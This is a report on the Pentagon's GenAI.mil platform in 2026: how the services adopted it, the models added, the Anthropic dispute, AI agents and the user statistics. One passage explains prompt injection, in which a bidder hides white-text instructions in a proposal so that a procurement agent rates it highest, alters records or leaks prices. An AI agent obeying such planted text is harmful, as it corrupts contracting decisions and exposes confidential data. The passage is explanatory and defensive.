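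DefenseScoop also found no clear guidance in the memo on what would happen to the data left behind. An Air Force spokesperson replied that data handling would follow established policies on records management, cybersecurity and data governance, and that the department was still finalizing a plan. The plan would comply with two federal standards, which mainly concern the choice of security and privacy controls. The spokesperson did not say whether the Air Force would archive or erase users' old conversations.

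In hindsight, it gives some support to the Army chief information officer's earlier worry about official records in early government chatbots. But it doesn't show that the Air Force broke any records rule, and the spokesperson said the Air Force would follow those rules.

The Marine Corps, whose members had also used NIPRGPT, took a selective approach. Its AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, said in January that it would help users with "high priority transition requirements" as the need arose, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*. The Air Force does not appear to have said publicly what it did with the remaining data. The shutdown date is also slightly unclear. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed 31 December to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the Marine Corps order of 21 January still described NIPRGPT as "in the process of sunsetting".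 The spokesperson credited NIPRGPT with supplying usage data and helping to shape the rules for its successor.

### The services choose

By early February 2026, five of the six military services had adopted GenAI.mil as their main platform, a Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. Its personnel could also use GenAI.mil, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025) had announced in December.

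The services adopted GenAI.mil in different ways. The Department of the Air Force made it the enterprise platform for the Air Force and the Space Force, MeriTalk reported. The Marine Corps moved general-purpose use to GenAI.mil and required commands to get approval before buying or building anything separate, but it let Marines keep using other authorized systems, such as CamoGPT.

The Navy was the strictest. In a memo of 28 January, its leaders made GenAI.mil mandatory and gave all Department of the Navy organizations until 30 April to move to it. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that commands also had 15 days to list every generative AI tool they had or planned, on classified and unclassified systems, so that the Navy could start consolidating them. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, so the memo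 seems to conflict with the freedom that Marines had received a week earlier.

The Army opened GenAI.mil to all its people and kept CamoGPT and the Ask Sage Workspace. Colonel Dave Butler, an Army spokesman, said in DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) that the Army was using GenAI.mil every day and applying lessons from its older platforms to improve it.

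Parts of the department still allowed other AI tools in February, when Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GenAI.mil was "the only approved AI platform". Army spokesmen had said in late January that the service's other tools were staying, and the Marine Corps had permitted CamoGPT in a written order. The magazine's description was most accurate for the Navy, where GenAI.mil was compulsory, though commands had until the end of April to switch.

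## GenAI.mil in 2026: more models, AI agents and the usage figures

For almost nine months after its launch, GenAI.mil was essentially a Gemini site. Google kept its models current, but adding other companies' models took much longer. Users got Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, eight weeks after Google's commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*. On 19 May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the department and the public on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who directs defense strategy at Google's public sector business, called the simultaneous release unprecedented in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS.

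### ChatGPT and Grok

In December 2025 the department signed an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to add its Grok models to GenAI.mil "soon" (Department of War, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). In January, Hegseth said Grok would go live that month (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). ChatGPT followed on 9 February, when officials announced a partnership with OpenAI (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*).

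The department did not launch either product until 31 August, though some reporters had taken the announcements for launches. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* reported in February that the site had added Grok on 22 December, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also counted it among the available models. But Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) found that the Pentagon had announced no formal deployment of Grok since the agreement. Some staff may have had a trial version before the general launch.

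Security work explains at least part of the wait. Developers began building a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in "early July". A former defense official told Nextgov the process was "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

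Both new products have Impact Level 5 authorization. OpenAI's product, which the Department of War calls ChatGPT Mil, launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job). Grok for Government, sold under the name Starshield AI, lets users choose between faster answers and longer reasoning. It also has reusable "playbooks", which the Department of War says can preserve a unit's knowledge. One defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

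OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data would stay in the government environment and would not train its "public or commercial models". That promise leaves the same gaps as Google's.

The department said that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. But a unit that builds custom GPTs in ChatGPT, playbooks in Grok and agents in Gemini may not be able to move them between tools. Neither launch announcement mentions a way to do so.

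### Why Claude is missing

When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that Anthropic's Claude would join it too, but the plan failed because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on limits on its use. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use any product it bought for whatever its leaders considered lawful purposes, Vincent reports. Those purposes could include uses that Anthropic wanted to prohibit. OpenAI had said in February that its models on GenAI.mil would support "all lawful uses".

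The dispute became public in January, when Hegseth criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September at the latest, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products the government regards as a security threat. It also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

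In late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation was unlawful. Claude was still not on GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok were added a few days later. The ruling dealt with how the government had treated Anthropic, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on contract terms before Claude could be added.

The disputed uses have little to do with what people do on GenAI.mil. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the site's models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have made almost no difference to someone drafting a travel policy. The limit on surveillance might have mattered more, since these tools are good at sorting through large numbers of documents. NIPRGPT reportedly included Claude, so some of its users lost access to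 a model because of a dispute about uses that were not part of their work.

### Agents that anyone can build

On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to Gemini for Government. Users describe a task in ordinary English, and the software sets up an AI agent to do it, with little or no programming. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, suggests agents that draft reading packs before meetings, write award submissions, or break a large project into a checklist. People can read the text these agents produce before using it.

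Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that LLMs were changing from a chat window into a platform that "can run tasks on its own". The agents are authorized at Impact Level 5, but that covers only the data an agent may handle, not whether it should be able to change a file or send a message without human approval.

A contracting officer might build an agent that reads bidders' proposals, copies prices into a spreadsheet, checks them against the requirements and drafts a recommendation. In a chat, the officer would see each answer before asking the next question, but an agent moves to the next step without waiting for review, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step job correctly only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them.

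A bidder could also hide a line in its proposal, in tiny white letters, telling any AI system to rate the proposal highest. Security researchers call this "prompt injection". It can work because an LLM receives both its instructions and its documents as text, so it may follow instructions contained in a document. In a chatbot, this might produce a bad summary. If an agent can also edit the spreadsheet or e-mail the result, the hidden line could cause it to change an official record or send out a competitor's prices. The officer could reduce the danger by giving the agent read-only access to the proposals and approving each change it makes. Kelly did not discuss such limits in the announcement of Agent Designer.

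People took up the tool quickly, building 100,000 agents by 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A month later, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported an official count of more than 870,000 agent sessions. That averages fewer than nine sessions per agent, or even fewer if more agents were built in between. Many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers tried a few times, although a small number may get heavy use.

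By September the department was reconsidering how it fits agents into its work. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, was worried about computing capacity. Agents make the problem worse because one request can run the model many times. Stanley wanted to match the size of the model to the job. NIPRGPT's developers had complained of the same shortage two years earlier, when that tool had far fewer users.

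### GAMECHANGER moves in

GenAI.mil also absorbed GAMECHANGER, an older AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. The CDAO (2026) announced on 23 June that it would move the tool's policy search from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil on 26 June. Stanley said the new location was open to all the department's employees and would make the tool easier to find.

Users can now search official policy from the same site, which could help with the early complaints about web grounding. But they have to know to use the policy search, and the newest document in a collection is not always the one that applies to their unit. The CDAO said GAMECHANGER often cut research "from months down to hours", but gave no example.

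### How many people use it

Officials have given many user counts for GenAI.mil, and they do not all measure the same thing. In June, Pentagon CTO Emil Michael said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). At the start of July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported a total of almost 1.7 million. The largest figure, more than 2 million users, is for a single week (Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

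| Reported in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users | A Pentagon official, in DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, in DefenseScoop |
| April | More than 1.3 million | People actively using the site | Gavin Kliger, in Nextgov |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | Users, with more than 57 million prompts between them | Michael's office, in CDO Magazine |
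| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Emil Michael, in DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the site | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Unique users | Department of War |
| 23 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" the site, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | James Mazol, Michael's deputy, in Harper |
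| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | A senior official, in Defense One |

According to the May figures, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, or about 44 each. GenAI.mil had been open for a little over 23 weeks, so the average user had sent about two prompts a week. Adjusting for people who joined later raises this only to roughly 2.2, because the site already had a million users after its first month.

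The average of about 2.4 million prompts a week up to May is very hard to reconcile with 1.5 million daily users in June. If each of those users sent just one prompt per working day, they would produce 7.5 million a week, so use would have had to triple within weeks. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is much more plausible. At one prompt per working day, they would send 2.5 million a week, although people who rely on a chatbot usually send more than one a day.

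Michael may have been speaking loosely. In May he had already given 1.5 million as the size of the department's AI "user base", according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), which put GenAI.mil itself at 1.3 million. The larger number might have included people using other tools, such as the Army's. But *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated his remark in its strongest form, reporting that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users.

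The September figures also conflict, because more than 2 million different people cannot have used the site in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since officials had been giving roughly 1.7 million since July and the arrival of ChatGPT could have brought in many new people. Or the weekly figure may have been a count of logins or visits, which could include the same person several times.

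The starting point for this growth is also unclear. Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, although 700,000 people had tried NIPRGPT alone by then. Smith dated the 80,000 figure to "a year ago", or about May 2025, and Mazol dated it to the start of Trump's second term in January 2025. NIPRGPT had reached 80,000 users in its first three months, by about September 2024, so officials may have been reusing that figure.

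The 80,000 figure can be read more charitably. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, takes it to mean people using commercial tools, which might leave out NIPRGPT. Or it might count only regular users, in which case comparing it with everyone who has ever opened GenAI.mil exaggerates the growth. The rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million is 1,775%, but from NIPRGPT's 700,000 it would be about 114%. GenAI.mil would still have reached more than twice as many people in six months as NIPRGPT had in 18.

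Kliger called the growth "organic" and said the department made the tools available without prescribing their use. His account omits Hegseth's instruction to use AI immediately and the Navy's decision to make GenAI.mil compulsory. Glassman said his colleagues were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Presumably at least some people logged in because their superiors expected it, though that would not explain half a million people coming back nearly every day.

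The share of the workforce using GenAI.mil depends on who is counted. The 1.7 million users are 57% of the three million people the department usually cites, but 49% of the 3.5 million that Michael mentioned in June. Marcuse put the share at more than 42%, which implies a total of about four million. A target of 100% would not be sensible because, as Glassman pointed out, the department employs many mechanics, who do not spend the day typing.

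### Claimed time savings

Michael's best-known example is a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. He presented it as the kind of use people were discovering, but did not name the report or say who had timed the work. The potential savings are real because Congress requests so many reports, about 1,400 in 2020 by a count Rogelberg cites. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the department would gain 273,000 hours a year, equal to about 137 full-time employees. That would help a short-staffed office, but it is a small part of a workforce of three million.

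Glassman told a similar story about a team that had lost staff. He asked the team to use GenAI.mil for a congressional report, and about a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. This is at least a judgment of quality, but it came from the team that wrote the report, and Glassman did not say which report it was.

Kliger's team gave Nextgov two further examples:

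- A user at Navy Recruiting Command built an automated database of personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years. The team estimated that the database saves ten weeks of labor a year. If one person worked on it full time, it would repay the effort in about 16 months.
- A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of statements of work "from weeks to hours", which helped the laboratory win $1 million in last-minute funding. The money is not a saving for the government as a whole, because the laboratory will spend it, but it shows why speed can matter at the end of a budget cycle.

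Nextgov reports no independent check on either the statement of work or the congressional report. The statement of work that the director received in hours could be good, or it could be poor enough to cause trouble once a contractor starts work. Finishing a congressional report in five hours is impressive if that time included verifying the figures, but worrying otherwise.

Glassman doubts that the department will ever have "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, any more than it could measure what it gained by replacing typewriters with personal computers. He has a point about the department as a whole, but a single type of document is much easier to test, and the department has plenty of routine reports to try. Two teams could write the same report, one with GenAI.mil and one without, and a reviewer who did not know which was which could grade both. The department could then compare the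 hours each team spent, including corrections.

### Oversight and training

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at AI and privacy across government in March 2026. Experts told the GAO that AI could make it easier to connect government records, but also easier to produce false information or use personal data for the wrong purpose. Rogelberg reports that the GAO asked the White House budget office to identify the privacy risks and give agencies guidance, warning that agencies might otherwise expose sensitive information. These findings were general and did not come from an audit of GenAI.mil.

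Nextgov and Quiroz-Gutierrez mention no data leak from GenAI.mil in their accounts of the August launch. This is weak reassurance, since an employee who pastes the wrong file into a chatbot may never notice, and the department has no obvious reason to publicize a small leak. In February, DefenseScoop found the department "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was handling concerns over data leakage and the lack of rigorous training.

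Michael was relaxed about the risks in June. He said that GenAI.mil had guardrails and written policies, and compared it to a web browser, which people can also misuse. The comparison fits deliberate misuse better than honest mistakes, because a browser does not write plausible false sentences into a report or carry out ten steps unsupervised. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users, and there was still a waiting list.
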